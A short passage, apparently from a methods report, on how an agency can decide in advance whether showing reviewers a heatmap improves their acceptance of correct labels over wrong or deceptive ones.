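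Before anyone sees the results, the agency should set the cost ratio r and estimate how often it expects accidental errors and deceptions for each important label. It can then put the measured values of g and h into the formula, with a separate h for deceptions. For example, if it expects 5% of labels to be wrong and sets r at 10, the heatmap gives a net benefit only if it raises acceptance of correct labels by more than about half the percentage-point rise in acceptance of wrong ones. If the margin of error includes a net loss, the agency should keep the heatmap hidden and collect more data.
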